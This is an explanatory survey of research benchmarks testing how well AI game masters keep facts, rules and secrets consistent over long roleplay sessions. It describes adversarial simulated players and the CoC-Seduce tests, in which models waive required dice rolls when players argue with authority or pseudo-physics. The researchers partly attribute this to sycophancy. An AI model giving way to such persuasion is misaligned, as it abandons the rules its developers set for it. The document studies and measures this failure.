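# How Well AI Roleplay Agents Keep Character, Rules and World State over Long Sessions

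## What an AI game master has to keep consistent

An AI game master is a language model that runs a role-playing game in text. It describes an invented world, speaks for everyone except the player's character, and decides what happens when the player tries something. The player can type anything, and a session may run to hundreds of exchanges. Whatever the game master has said about the world should stay true until the story changes it.

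AI game masters draw on interactive fiction and tabletop roleplaying. Interactive fiction is software that presents a world in text and lets the reader act in it by typing commands. Its first well-known example, *Colossal Cave Adventure* (1976), took commands of one or two words. In tabletop roleplaying, each player speaks for one character, and another participant, the game master, speaks for the rest of the world. The best-known tabletop roleplaying game, Dungeons & Dragons (1974), calls its game master the Dungeon Master. AI game masters combine typed play with the tabletop player's freedom to attempt anything. AI Dungeon brought this combination to the general public in 2019.

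### The job at the table

In D&D Beyond's *Playing the Game*, the official rules for newcomers, play is a loop in which the game master describes a scene, the players say what their characters do, and the game master narrates the results, which usually lead to another decision. A turn is one player input and the reply to it.

Deciding the results of actions takes most of the game master's judgement. When an adventurer crosses an empty room and tries an ordinary door, the game master needs no rule because the door simply opens. If the door is locked, the outcome is uncertain, so dice decide it. The player rolls a twenty-sided die and adds bonuses for the character's talent and training. The attempt succeeds if the total reaches a number the game master has set, typically 15 for a medium-difficulty task. A nimble character trained in picking locks might add 5, and so would need a roll of 10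 or higher, which has a 55% chance.

According to D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, a guide for game masters, the game master also decides how much to tell the players and when, within the limits of what the characters could know or perceive. The guide advises game masters to write down how they interpret an unclear rule, take notes at the end of a session, and admit mistakes and move on.

Human game masters find it hard to keep a game consistent. A campaign, a linked series of adventures, can last months or years, and players keep adding facts and improvised rules to the world, as Zhu, Martin and colleagues point out in *CALYPSO* (2023). One of the seven game masters they interviewed said that running the story while tracking the monsters' statistics overwhelmed their short-term memory. To help, the researchers used a language model to summarise and brainstorm for a human game master, who kept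 the final say, whereas an AI game master works without that human.

### Worlds in code and worlds in prose

The classic text adventure automates the game master's job by storing the world. *Zork*, a 1979 paper by Lebling, Blank and Anderson, explains how their game of that name works. Its dungeon is a database of 191 rooms and 211 objects, each with properties. A parser reduces the player's sentence to an action and the objects involved, so that "Knock down the thief with the rusty knife" becomes little more than STRIKE, THIEF, RUSTY-KNIFE. Small functions attached to the action, the objects and the room can then block the command or carry it out, and the game prints the outcome.

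A door in a text adventure takes a few lines of code. *Doors*, a chapter in the manual for Inform, a system for writing text adventures, gives the example of a stone door with the attributes openable, lockable and locked, plus the name of the key that fits it. The locked attribute stays the same even if the player pleads or insists they opened the door yesterday.

Programmed worlds have faults too. The stone door also needs the attribute "static", or players can carry it off like any other object. According to Inform, experienced testers always try this, and in a new game they usually succeed with one or two doors. The author can fix that sort of fault in a particular line of code. A more serious limitation is how few actions these worlds support. *Zork* has a vocabulary of 908 words and 71 distinct actions, and a player can jam a door with a chair leg only if an author thought of it.

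A language model can handle the chair leg easily. But when it writes that the door is locked, that sentence is the only record of the lock, and nothing outside the model prevents it from later writing that the door swings open. Some designers put a program back into the system. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IF:CARGO, in which a language model translates the player's words into commands, and a game engine validates and executes them. External state is world state that is stored in a program or database outside the model's text and changes only through defined operations.

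### How a language model writes a turn

Before play begins, a developer writes a system prompt: standing instructions that usually include the characters, the rules and any secrets of the setting. On each turn the model receives this prompt, the conversation so far and the player's new message. It then produces a reply token by token, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Write *S* for the system prompt, *u* for the player's inputs, *y* for the replies and *M* for the model, and the reply at turn *t* is

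*y*ₜ = *M*(*S*, *u*₁, *y*₁, …, *u*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

with some randomness in the choice of words. The documentation from OpenAI describes each such request as "independent and stateless". A service can store the conversation and supply it again automatically, but what it stores is still a conversation. The model has to work out the door, the key and the innkeeper from the text every time.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI game masters, gives this as one reason why models contradict themselves over long sessions. This is plausible, but the experiments do not separate it from the other proposed causes, such as a tendency to give in when a player insists.

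If neither the system prompt nor the conversation establishes who is behind a locked door, the game has no answer yet. The model invents one when a reply needs it, and two runs from the same point may produce different answers.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account when writing a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and lists a size of one million tokens for the company's current models. When a conversation outgrows the window, the service may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which can lose details such as who holds a key.

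Context length used to be a much tighter constraint. For *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues (2022) gathered 896 campaigns that people had played by posting on a web forum. The average campaign ran to 64,941 words, or roughly 87,000 tokens at the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words. The study's model was given only the seven most recent posts when it wrote a new one, whereas a million-token window would hold eleven average campaigns. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the text in the window grows, so a fact can be in the window and still fail to affect the reply.

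### Persona, rules and world state

A persona is the character a developer tells the model to play, including its knowledge, traits and way of speaking. A game master usually has to maintain several at once. Persona drift is unintended departure from the assigned persona as the conversation gets longer. Rule adherence means following the game's stated rules whenever they apply, whatever the player says. World state is everything true in the fictional world at a given moment, including where things are, who owns them and who knows what.

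What a character knows is part of both its persona and the world state. In *Memory and Knowledge for Characters* (2019), Emily Short, a writer and designer of interactive fiction, uses a murder to distinguish a fact from a character's knowledge of it. That the weapon was a knife is one fact, and that Bob knows it is another. Bob may also know that Sue knows. A character can therefore say something false without the game master making an error. An innkeeper who denies having a key may be lying, but if the narration says he has no key when he does, the game master has made a mistake.

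Checking any of this requires a written record of the facts. Ma and colleagues use a fact ledger, a list of established facts that changes with the story. They also keep a fixed set of commitments, which are conditions the story must meet. A commitment can require that something stay true over a stretch of the story, that one event come before another, or that the player reach some goal.

### One locked door

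Suppose a player's character, Ilse, is staying at a harbour inn. By turn 10, the game master has established that the cellar door is locked and that the innkeeper, Corrow, keeps the only key on his belt. Corrow is surly and dislikes strangers. Ilse needs a total of at least 15 to pick the lock, and she adds 5 to her roll. The system prompt also contains a secret: the town's missing harbourmaster is hiding in the cellar. Ilse must not learn this until she finds a certain letter.

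After a long conversation upstairs, the player writes that Ilse goes down to the cellar and steps inside. The reply describes the cold air and the smell of tar, although nobody has unlocked the door. This is a factual contradiction, and Ma and colleagues introduce their problem with a nearly identical example. They also describe a worse, related error, in which the narrator rewrites the past to erase something the player has done.

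Now suppose the player stays outside and writes that Ilse has opened a hundred locks like this one, and that the lock clicks open. If the game master accepts this, its reply contradicts no fact, since Ilse can pick locks. But it skips the roll that the rule requires, which Ilse would fail 45% of the time. A checker that only compared the reply with a list of facts could miss the error.

Or she says please, and Corrow apologises for the inconvenience, hands over the key and asks whether he can help with anything else. He has broken character, because the surly innkeeper now talks like a customer-service assistant. Talking outside the fiction doesn't break character in this way. Tabletop players switch between speaking as their characters and discussing the rules, and pausing to ask for a roll is part of a game master's job.

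Suppose a player's character, Ilse, puts her ear to the door, and the game master replies that she hears the harbourmaster coughing. The harbourmaster is in the room, so the reply is true of the world. But it breaks the commitment about the order of events, because Ilse has not found the letter and cannot tell whose cough it is. The game master could fairly have told her that she heard a cough, without naming the harbourmaster.

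Finally, she wedges a chair under the handle, and the reply carries on with Corrow grumbling about the weather. The game master has ignored the player's action. Under the benchmark's rules, a narrator may block or redirect what the player tries, provided it acknowledges the attempt and explains the outcome, so the game master could have replied that the chair was too low to reach the handle.

Facts can still change during play. If Ilse steals the key and unlocks the cellar door, "the cellar door is locked" stops being true, and the ledger should change too. Ma and colleagues mark such a fact as negated, which keeps it on record but takes it out of later checks. Corrow can also change if something in the story causes it. If Ilse pulls his daughter out of the harbour, he could plausibly put the key on the table the next morning without a word. Giving her the key on turn 11 just because the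 player asked twice would be an error. Whether a cause is good enough is partly a matter of taste, so changes in a character are harder to score than changes in whether a door is locked.

### Consistency and good writing

A session can be free of contradictions and still be dull. Ma and colleagues call logical consistency "necessary but not sufficient" for a compelling story. The problem is harder to notice when a session is engaging but inconsistent, because readers have little reason to go back and check a well-written reply.

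Signs of this appear in early work on Dungeons & Dragons. After the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, *Computers Play Go, Computers Play Chess, Humans Play Dungeons and Dragons* (Ellis and Hendler, 2017) proposed human-oriented games of this kind as the challenge for the next decade. Callison-Burch and colleagues turned the idea into two tasks for a dialogue system. It had to write the next post in a game and state the condition of the game at that point, such as a character's class or whether a fight was on. They trained versions of LaMDA, a Google conversation model with 64 billion parameters, on their forum games. Raters found that 90% of one version's posts made sense, compared with 92% of the human players' posts. The version trained for the second task got every tracked item right at once 58% of the time, a measure called joint accuracy. The researchers concluded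 that tracking the full state of a game might require additional machinery.

The 58% is a rough figure, since the reference answers came from pattern-matching rules that made mistakes, and LaMDA is far behind the models of 2026. The raters behind the 90% saw only the last seven posts, as the model did, so a reply that contradicted something from twenty posts back would have looked sensible to them.

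### Why researchers test on games

A game's rules and starting facts can be written down before play begins, so a checker can compare each reply against them. Players are still free to lie, take shortcuts or act strangely, and a mistake such as opening a cellar door that should stay shut harms no one. Ma and colleagues see the same structure in a coding agent, which must carry out a new request without silently breaking what it built before, but they add that each field would have to define its own facts, commitments and checks.

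Methods for this kind of testing are newer than game-playing research in general. Luo and colleagues find that evaluation is most standardised for AIs playing bounded games, and less settled for learned worlds that must maintain a persistent state or systems that must keep adapting during live play.

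## Automated audits of complete game sessions

To find out how often a game master makes mistakes like those at the harbour inn, researchers can let it run whole games and check every reply. Doing this by hand is slow, because the reader has to compare each reply with everything that came before it. Ma and colleagues automated the process with NCP-Bench (for "narrative commitment preservation"), a benchmark they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. One language model runs the game, another plays it, and an auditor checks every reply. The auditor is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or checks another model's output.

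### A hundred films as game worlds

Each of the 100 worlds comes from the plot summary of a film, such as *Alien*, *Toy Story* or *Casino Royale*, and the player takes the role of one of the film's characters. A language model turned each summary into a written specification. Human experts then reviewed every specification, correcting small faults and regenerating the bad ones.

Every specification has an initial fact ledger, which contains only what the player's character could know when the game begins. In *Iron Man*, the player is the weapons manufacturer Tony Stark. The ledger places him at a demonstration site in Afghanistan and records that he has not started building any armour. When a player tries to skip ahead, the auditor can check the entries about what has not happened yet.

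The specification also lists the commitments, which Ma and colleagues divide into invariants, ordering commitments and achievements. One invariant in *Iron Man* is that Stark's captors must not learn about the armour before a certain point in the plot. An ordering commitment requires Stark to do forced labour in a workshop before he can secretly build the armour there. An achievement is a goal such as obtaining a piece of evidence. The average world has 12 commitments and 17 initial facts.

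Finally, a reference trajectory lists about 15 plot steps in order. Each step names an event that triggers it and a lasting change that completes it, so the auditor can measure how far a session has progressed.

On every turn, the game master receives the current ledger, the commitments and the current plot step, and it may write up to 150 words. Its prompt makes advancing that plot step the top priority, ahead of going along with the player's claims. Having to infer the state of the world from the conversation can't fully explain the game master's failures, because its prompt includes an up-to-date list of facts.

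The player is Gemini-2.5-Flash, instructed to make whatever move is most likely to expose an inconsistency. It sees only what a human player would see and must act within the fiction. It might accuse a suspect without evidence, misuse an object, or try to skip ahead in the plot, which Ma and colleagues call a speedrun.

After each reply the auditor, also Gemini-2.5-Flash, goes through four steps:

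1. **Conflict check.** It compares the reply with the ledger, the commitments and the player's input. If it finds a conflict, a second call re-examines the finding under a stricter standard of evidence.
2. **Fact update.** It adds lasting new facts to the ledger and marks outdated ones as negated.
3. **Plot update.** It moves on to the next plot step if the current one is complete.
4. **Commitment check.** It marks each commitment as satisfied or still pending.

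A session ends at the first confirmed conflict. For example, suppose the player announces on the first turn that Stark puts on his armour and flies away, and the game master describes the flight. The reply contradicts the ledger, since there is no armour, and breaks the commitment about the workshop, so the session ends after one turn. If no conflict is confirmed, play continues until turn 100, or until the player has reached every achievement, which counts as success.

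### Results for six models

Each model ran every world once. The survival rate is the share of sessions with no detected violation up to a given turn. GPT-5.2 did best, with a survival rate of 42% at turn 20. With 100 sessions, chance alone could move this figure by about ten points either way. The abstract that Ma and colleagues posted on the conference website gives 40% instead.

The table shows the results for all six models. Plot progress is the share of plot steps reached by the end of the session, and the last three columns give the share of sessions that ended with each type of conflict.

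| Model | Mean turns | Plot progress | Commitments satisfied | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player-input conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 10.9% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 10.6% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 13.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 10.4% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
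| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 5.2% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The figures for most models add up to more than 100% because a single reply can contain several types of conflict. Only 21 of the 600 sessions reached turn 100 without a conflict, and most of those still left some commitments unsatisfied.

Contradicting the ledger was the most common failure for every model. In *Alien*, the ledger placed Captain Dallas on the bridge, but the game master put him in a doorway and added "He's not on the bridge" without explaining how he had moved. Commitment conflicts often revealed information too early. In *Toy Story*, the game master wrote that no sight or sound gave any sign of Buzz Lightyear before any of the toys had heard of him. In a player-input conflict in *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, but the reply had the character delete it unsent.

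GPT-5.2 had the fewest fact and commitment conflicts. But it had the most player-input conflicts, partly because its longer sessions gave it more turns in which to ignore the player. Kimi-K2.5 had few player-input conflicts mainly because its sessions ended after about three turns.

GPT-5.2 also made very little progress through the plot. It took 33 turns to cover a tenth of the plot, which is one or two steps in an average trajectory. DeepSeek-V3.2 covered more of the plot in half as many turns before it failed. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and reached one of the 13 plot steps. A human author who ran the same world against the adversarial player reached all 13 in 19 turns, without a conflict. In a second session, aimed at lasting as long as possible, the author reached turn 100. This comparison covers only one person and one film, but it shows that at least one of the worlds is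 playable. The author's successful session satisfied only 7 of the 12 commitments, so a low figure in the "commitments satisfied" column doesn't necessarily mean that a session failed.

### Cooperative players

Because most people don't play to break the game, Ma and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini again with a player that followed the story sincerely. GPT-5.4-mini audited both these sessions and those with the adversarial player. Sessions averaged 46.1 turns with the sincere player, up from 22.2 with the adversarial one. The number of sessions reaching turn 100 rose from 3 to 19, though none of them satisfied every achievement commitment.

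The share of sessions ending in a fact conflict fell only from 60% in adversarial sessions to 56% in cooperative ones. This understates the improvement, because the cooperative sessions were twice as long and gave conflicts twice as many chances to occur. Per 100 turns, fact conflicts fell from 2.7 to 1.2. Player-input conflicts rose from 13% to 18% of sessions, but they also became rarer per turn. Overall, the risk of a session ending in conflict on any given turn fell from about 4.3% to 1.8%, so the adversary accounts for more than half the risk, at least for this model. At the remaining rate, four in five sessions would still end in conflict before turn 100.

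### From survival to risk per turn

If GPT-5.2 had the same risk of a conflict on every turn, its survival rate at turn 20 would be enough to work that risk out. Call the risk *h*. Then

(1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.42, so *h* ≈ 0.042

or 4.2% per turn. The survival rate at turn 100 would be 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%, and the mean session would last about 23 turns.

The actual mean was 32.9, so the risk was not constant. A constant risk would also be expected to leave only one or two of GPT-5.2's 100 sessions without a conflict. Its three conflict percentages add up to 95, so at least 5 sessions ended without one.

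The most likely cause is that some worlds are harder than others. If the risk were 14% per turn in half of the worlds and 1.2% in the other half, 5% of sessions in the hard worlds and 79% of those in the easy worlds would still be going at turn 20, or 42% overall. The mean length would be 33 turns. These figures match both of GPT-5.2's results, even though the risk within each session stays constant. Sessions in the hard worlds tend to end early, so most of those that remain are in the easy worlds.

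The numbers in the example are invented, but the worlds do vary widely, with 8 to 31 starting facts and 5 to 24 commitments. Alternatively, the risk may fall during a session, for instance because the game master settles into a scene where little happens, as GPT-5.2 may have done in *Iron Man*. Repeated sessions in the same world could distinguish between the two explanations, but each model played each world only once. In either case, the 4.2% is not a sound basis for projections over a long campaign.

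### How reliable is the auditor?

All of these figures depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a conflict. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with three different auditors. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5.2 found fact conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of sessions respectively. They differed more on commitment conflicts, at 26%, 32% and 41%. Five sessions ended without a conflict under each of the first two auditors, and none did under GPT-5.2. The auditor's ledger goes into the game master's next prompt, so changing the auditor also changes the session. Only the totals can therefore be compared, and they give little evidence of whether two auditors would judge the same reply the same way.

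Human experts also reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini. They disputed four, all fact conflicts where the auditor had been too strict about a change in the world or in what a character knew.

That is a low rate of false alarms, but Ma and colleagues give no rate for missed conflicts. To measure it, someone would have to read the replies that the auditor passed. The procedure favors missed conflicts over false alarms, because the second call can overturn a reported conflict, but nothing re-examines a reply that passed the first check. A missed contradiction may also enter the ledger as a new fact, and the auditor will then check the game master's later replies against it. If misses are common, the true survival rate of GPT-5.2 is lower than 42%.

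The measure is also harsh because it treats every conflict as fatal. In *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a game master described an inflated raft as deflated. At a real table, someone would point this out and the game would go on. Survival rates don't measure how well a model recovers from a mistake, or whether the mistake would have bothered anyone.

### Do quieter game masters last longer?

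GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, yet its sessions lasted longer than those of four newer models. This may be because the newer models introduced more in each reply. Every new person, object or event could contradict the ledger, so a game master that adds little has fewer chances to do so.

The table seems to support this. Kimi-K2.5 covered 3.6% of the plot per turn and GPT-5.2 only 0.3%, and the six models' ranking by progress per turn is the exact reverse of their ranking by session length. But this is weak evidence, because all the models ended up with similar plot progress, so dividing by the number of turns is bound to give shorter sessions higher rates. Even the *Iron Man* sessions that failed on turn 2 got credit for at least one plot step. A proper test would count the claims in each reply and the conflicts per claim, but Ma and colleagues report neither.

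*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WSE-bench, a benchmark that comes closer to testing the idea. It scores how much happens in a story separately from whether the story contradicts itself. Its 42 starting situations are set in a Chinese city in the year 1100, a simulated small town and seven plays, including *Hamlet* and *A Doll's House*. Each session runs for up to 20 turns. The game master offers a set of options and a fixed random sequence picks one, so the player doesn't type anything.

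Three LLM judges look for contradictions. A passage counts as one only if it makes a claim that cannot be true alongside a fact the story established earlier, and doesn't explain the change. Ignoring the player doesn't count. Other judges score what Chen and colleagues call richness from 0 to 100, based on the number of consequential developments per turn and their variety. A development that contradicts the story still counts towards richness.

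Chen and colleagues ran 12 models in 12 set-ups, for a total of 6,048 sessions. In the simplest set-up, one model decides everything and tells the story. In others, a separate model call proposes the actions of each of the four non-player characters, or a planner works out the events before the narrator writes them up.

Among the six newest models, giving each character its own call raised richness by 14.6 points and lowered consistency by 2.7, also on a 100-point scale. Adding the planner raised richness by 3.4 points and lowered consistency by 5.3. The planner had a much larger effect with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising richness by 12.1 points and lowering consistency by 11.8. One would expect this pattern if saying more exposes a model to more conflicts.

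However, GPT-5.6-sol gained 14.0 points of richness from separate character calls with no measurable loss of consistency. Its consistency scores were close to the maximum throughout, so a small loss would have been hard to detect, but its stories clearly became busier without many more contradictions. Grok-4.3 told much less eventful stories, yet for every set-up it was tested in, some other combination of model and set-up scored at least as high on both richness and consistency and higher on one of them. Telling less eventful stories may partly explain GPT-4o-mini's results in NCP-Bench, but the WSE-bench results suggest that models also differ in how many events they can keep consistent.

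### Newer models with an easier player

WSE-bench also comes closest to updating NCP-Bench, since it tests more recent models. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest consistency, averaging 99.0 across the 12 set-ups.

The score is the survival rate averaged over the 20 turns. Some sessions stop early for technical reasons, such as a badly formatted reply. Chen and colleagues handle these with a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that, at each turn, divides the number of first contradictions by the number of sessions still running without one. A session that crashes after turn 8 without a contradiction counts as consistent for those eight turns and then drops out of the calculation. This adjustment hardly affects GPT-5.6-sol, which produced 97.6% of the planned turns.

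If the risk of contradiction were the same on every turn, a score of 99.0 would mean a contradiction on about one turn in a thousand, and GPT-5.2's rate of 4.2% per turn in NCP-Bench would give a score of about 65. The whole difference can't be attributed to better models, because the two benchmarks have no game master model in common and their tests differ. The player in WSE-bench can't lie, insist or skip ahead, and the judges don't check commitments or whether the reply respects the player's action. The cooperative player in NCP-Bench showed how much the player alone can affect results. The WSE-bench score doesn't show how GPT-5.6-sol would perform with an adversarial player.

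Across the six newest models, the judges found a contradiction in 464 of 3,024 sessions (15%). Of the first contradictions, 56.1% came after turn 10. If the risk had been constant, slightly more than half would have come in the first ten turns, so the risk seems to have risen as the story grew. Errors about who people were or how they were related tended to come early and contradict the starting facts. Errors about the state of the world or of a character came later and more often contradicted something the narrator had added. A ten-turn test would have missed most of the first contradictions, and a 20-turn test can't measure how often contradictions occur by turn 60.

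Famous plots could also cause errors, because a model may reproduce the story from its training data instead of following the one in play. In NCP-Bench's version of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the game master had Indiana Jones complain about snakes before the plot had revealed his fear of them. Chen and colleagues tested whether worlds taken from well-known plays would produce more contradictions and found that they did not. The plays scored 83.5 for consistency, against 82.1 for the Chinese city and 78.1 for the simulated town. But their judges were looking for contradictions, so they may have missed lines that came too early without contradicting anything.

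One of the add-ons in WSE-bench updates a structured memory after every turn. It didn't reliably change the newest models' consistency either, and failed updates ended many sessions early. Every model already had the full story so far in its prompt, so the test doesn't show whether such a memory could replace a history too long to fit. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a benchmark of interactive literary worlds, removed world-state updates from a system built around them, and scene continuity got worse with both GPT-5.3-Chat and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

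The check on the WSE-bench judges is more informative than the one in NCP-Bench. Human annotators labelled 120 sessions without seeing the judges' verdicts, so the check could reveal missed contradictions as well as false alarms. The judges' majority verdict agreed with the annotators 85.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of contradictory sessions caught and the share of clean sessions passed, was 82.0%. The miss and false-alarm rates therefore add up to 36 percentage points. The sample excluded sessions where any judge was uncertain, which were probably the hardest. With error rates this high, a score of 99.0 suggests very few obvious contradictions but is not a precise measurement.

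### Rating whole sessions

Judges can also rate the overall quality of a session. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for stories that begin with a description of how the player feels. Each of nine models ran one session with each of eight simulated users, among them a grieving father and a doctoral student who could not face her dissertation. Three LLM judges rated the 72 sessions from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including coherence, which includes avoiding contradictions.

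Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on all 11 measures, with 4.04 for coherence. GPT-5.4 scored 3.04 for coherence and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.71, near the bottom. Yet in WSE-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two most consistent models among those with the best trade-offs between consistency and richness. The tasks differ, and a coherence rating also covers cause and effect and whether a reply fits the scene, so a low coherence rating is a poor guide to how often a model contradicts itself.

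The ratings also depend heavily on the judge. For the same sessions, GPT-5.4-mini gave an average of 1.97 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 3.58. *DynSess* (2026), a benchmark for role-playing characters, averages three scores per dimension for each session. This reduces chance variation but can't correct for a judge that always scores too low. Huang and colleagues averaged over their three judges and also recruited 12 people, who played through stories based on their own experiences and rated 80 of them. The participants put the same two models at the top as the judges did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but ranked the middle of the field differently.

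The most useful part of NARRA-Gym for this subject may be its close reading of the eight sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest-rated model. Three sessions contradicted established facts, six ignored context, and six failed to notice what the user was resisting. In the weakest session, a doctoral student described shame and paralysis, and the story turned them into a practical problem to get through, but an auditor checking only for contradictions could have passed the whole session.

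## Tests of single rulings against persuasive players

Audits of whole sessions look mainly for contradictions, so they can miss a skipped dice roll. To find out how often models skip a roll because of what the player says, researchers can describe a single action outside the session and ask the model whether it needs a roll.

*Seduced by the Narrative* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoC-Seduce, a benchmark of such rulings. "CoC" stands for *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop game of horror and investigation in which the game master is called the Keeper.

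### When an action needs a roll

*The Game System*, publisher Chaosium's summary of the rules, reserves skill rolls for dramatic situations. Running down a rubble-strewn corridor with monsters in pursuit requires a roll, but walking down a well-lit hallway does not. The player rolls a number from 1 to 100 and succeeds at a regular task if the result is at most the character's skill value, or at a difficult task if it is at most half that value. A character with a Jump skill of 60 has a 60% chance of making a regular leap and a 30% chance of making a difficult one.

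That number already includes the character's expertise, which affects the odds of success. Whether a roll is needed depends on the situation. A good method or favourable conditions can give the player an extra die, but a player who argues that the character is too skilled to need a roll is asking to turn a 60% chance into a certainty.

In one CoC-Seduce scenario, set in ancient China, the player wants to jump from the roof of a magistrate's compound to a teahouse balcony. Heavy rain has made the roof tiles slick, and the gap is wide, with a rocky courtyard below. The benchmark words every action in four styles, and the last column of the table gives the average failure rate for each style over all the actions that need a roll.

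| Style | How the player words the jump | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Takes a running start and tries to jump the gap | 3.63% |
| Authority | Is an imperial scout, used to rooftop chases, who can easily clear it | 9.58% |
| Pseudo-logic | Explains that rain creates surface tension on the tiles, so feet planted at 45 degrees will carry the jump twice as far | 17.05% |
| Omission | Successfully runs and leaps across | 6.78% |

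The correct ruling is a roll in all four cases, because the tiles are just as wet whatever the player says about them.

### How the benchmark works

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the samples. Each covered 16 skills, such as climbing, dodging, first aid and library use, in four settings: a 1920s city, a 2020s city, the wilderness and ancient China. For every skill in every setting, each model wrote six risky situations and worded the player's action in the four styles, for a total of 1,536 samples per model. Each model also wrote 256 samples in which the action is routine and should simply succeed, bringing the total for all three to 5,376. Chen, Shen and colleagues left out social skills such as persuasion because human Keepers disagree too much about when those need a roll.

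Expert Keepers reviewed all the samples and corrected some. A second Keeper then reviewed every sample independently, and a third checked a random 10%.

Each of 22 models ruled on each sample in a separate request. The prompt contained the true situation, the player's statement and the setting. The model's instructions were to treat the situation as objective reality and to call for a roll if and only if the situation implied meaningful risk or difficulty. The model answered yes or no, named the skill to roll, and gave a reason in at most 30 words.

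A false pass is a ruling that lets an action succeed without a required roll. A false check is a ruling that calls for a roll on an action that should succeed automatically.

### Results for 22 models

The models' false-pass rates averaged 9.26%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest, at 2.8%, and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 21.2%. When the player used pseudo-logic, GPT-5.4 waived the roll 43% of the time.

Twenty of the models together made only 13 false checks in 15,360 rulings on routine actions. Chen, Shen and colleagues conclude that models are systematically biased toward leniency. Almost all the errors were lenient, but the routine samples were also very easy, because the instructions for writing them ruled out any obstacle, opponent or hazard. Borderline actions, where a cautious Keeper would ask for a roll and a relaxed one wouldn't, would be a better test of bias.

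A program that always required a roll would get only the routine samples wrong, for an overall failure rate of 14.3%. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1 all failed more often.

Unclear samples can't explain much of this. Qwen3-235B-Instruct failed on 21.7% of the pseudo-logic samples but made only one mistake on the 1,152 neutral samples and two on the 768 routine ones, so the right answer seems to have been clear when the player spoke plainly.

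However, the pseudo-logic figures may be somewhat too high. The prompt required models to resolve impossible actions as automatic failures, without a roll, and the answer had no field for whether the action succeeded. If a model read the speech about surface tension and decided the leap was impossible, its "no roll" would count as a false pass even though the player gained nothing. The models' short written reasons could show how often this happened.

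A model must also choose the right skill for the roll. When 20 of the models correctly asked for a roll, they named the wrong skill 5.8% of the time on average. This matters to the player because a character might have a 70 in one skill and a 20 in another.

### Newer models and reasoning models

False-pass rates rose with some new releases and fell with others. OpenAI's rose from 16.7% for GPT-5 to 21.2% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 8.4% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's rose from 2.8% for V3.2 to 12.3% for V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 stayed between 3.6% and 5.6%. The benchmark has no results for the strongest models of December 2026, and the existing rates are too uneven to predict them reliably.

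Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did no better as a group. The closest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-235B. The reasoning version had a false-pass rate of 12.7%, against 10.0% for the version that answers directly. It was slightly harder to persuade with authority or pseudo-logic, but it did worse on the other two styles, failing on 5.6% of neutral statements, against 0.1%, and 11.6% of omissions, against 1.4%. Perhaps reasoning at length sometimes leads a model to reasons for treating an action as easy that the player never gave.

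The distinction between standard and reasoning models is rough. Chen, Shen and colleagues class GPT-5 as a standard model, but it averaged 16 seconds per ruling, while DeepSeek-R1, which they class as a reasoning model, averaged 14.

### The effect of who wrote the samples

The choice of writer affected the failure rate about as much as the choice of game master. Samples written by Gemini 3.5 Flash produced an average failure rate of 17.00%, compared with 2.11% for those written by GPT-5.4.

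Length doesn't explain the gap, because Claude wrote the longest statements by far. Gemini tended to describe concrete physical details, such as heat or the structure of a wall, which may persuade models more. But each writer also invented its own situations, so Gemini may have described milder dangers. Comparing the three sets of neutral statements would help separate these explanations.

GPT models did much better on samples written by GPT than on the others, while Gemini models did worse on samples written by Gemini. This is little evidence of whether a model resists its own family's style, because models in general did better on GPT's samples and worse on Gemini's.

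The 9.26% is therefore an average over three writers, none of them human, and a fourth could raise or lower it considerably.

### Is the model trying to please the player?

Chen, Shen and colleagues attribute the false passes largely to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user says or wants. Developers train models to be helpful, and in a game the answer that pleases the player is usually that the leap succeeds. Sycophancy is a plausible cause of rule failures, and it would explain why the errors favour the player.

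Wording changed the rulings in this experiment. The four versions of an action share the same situation, but the average failure rate rises by 13.4 percentage points from neutral to pseudo-logic. The experiment doesn't show why. A model might accept the bad physics as true, or it might treat the player's statement as a passage of fiction to continue, which Chen, Shen and colleagues also suggest. With the imperial scout, it might take the claim as information about the character, since the prompt includes no character sheet to check it against.

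Pseudo-logic worked two and a half times as often as omission, in which the player declares outright that the jump succeeded. If the models were only accommodating the player, the two styles should have worked about equally often. The difference is some evidence that the content of the argument also matters.

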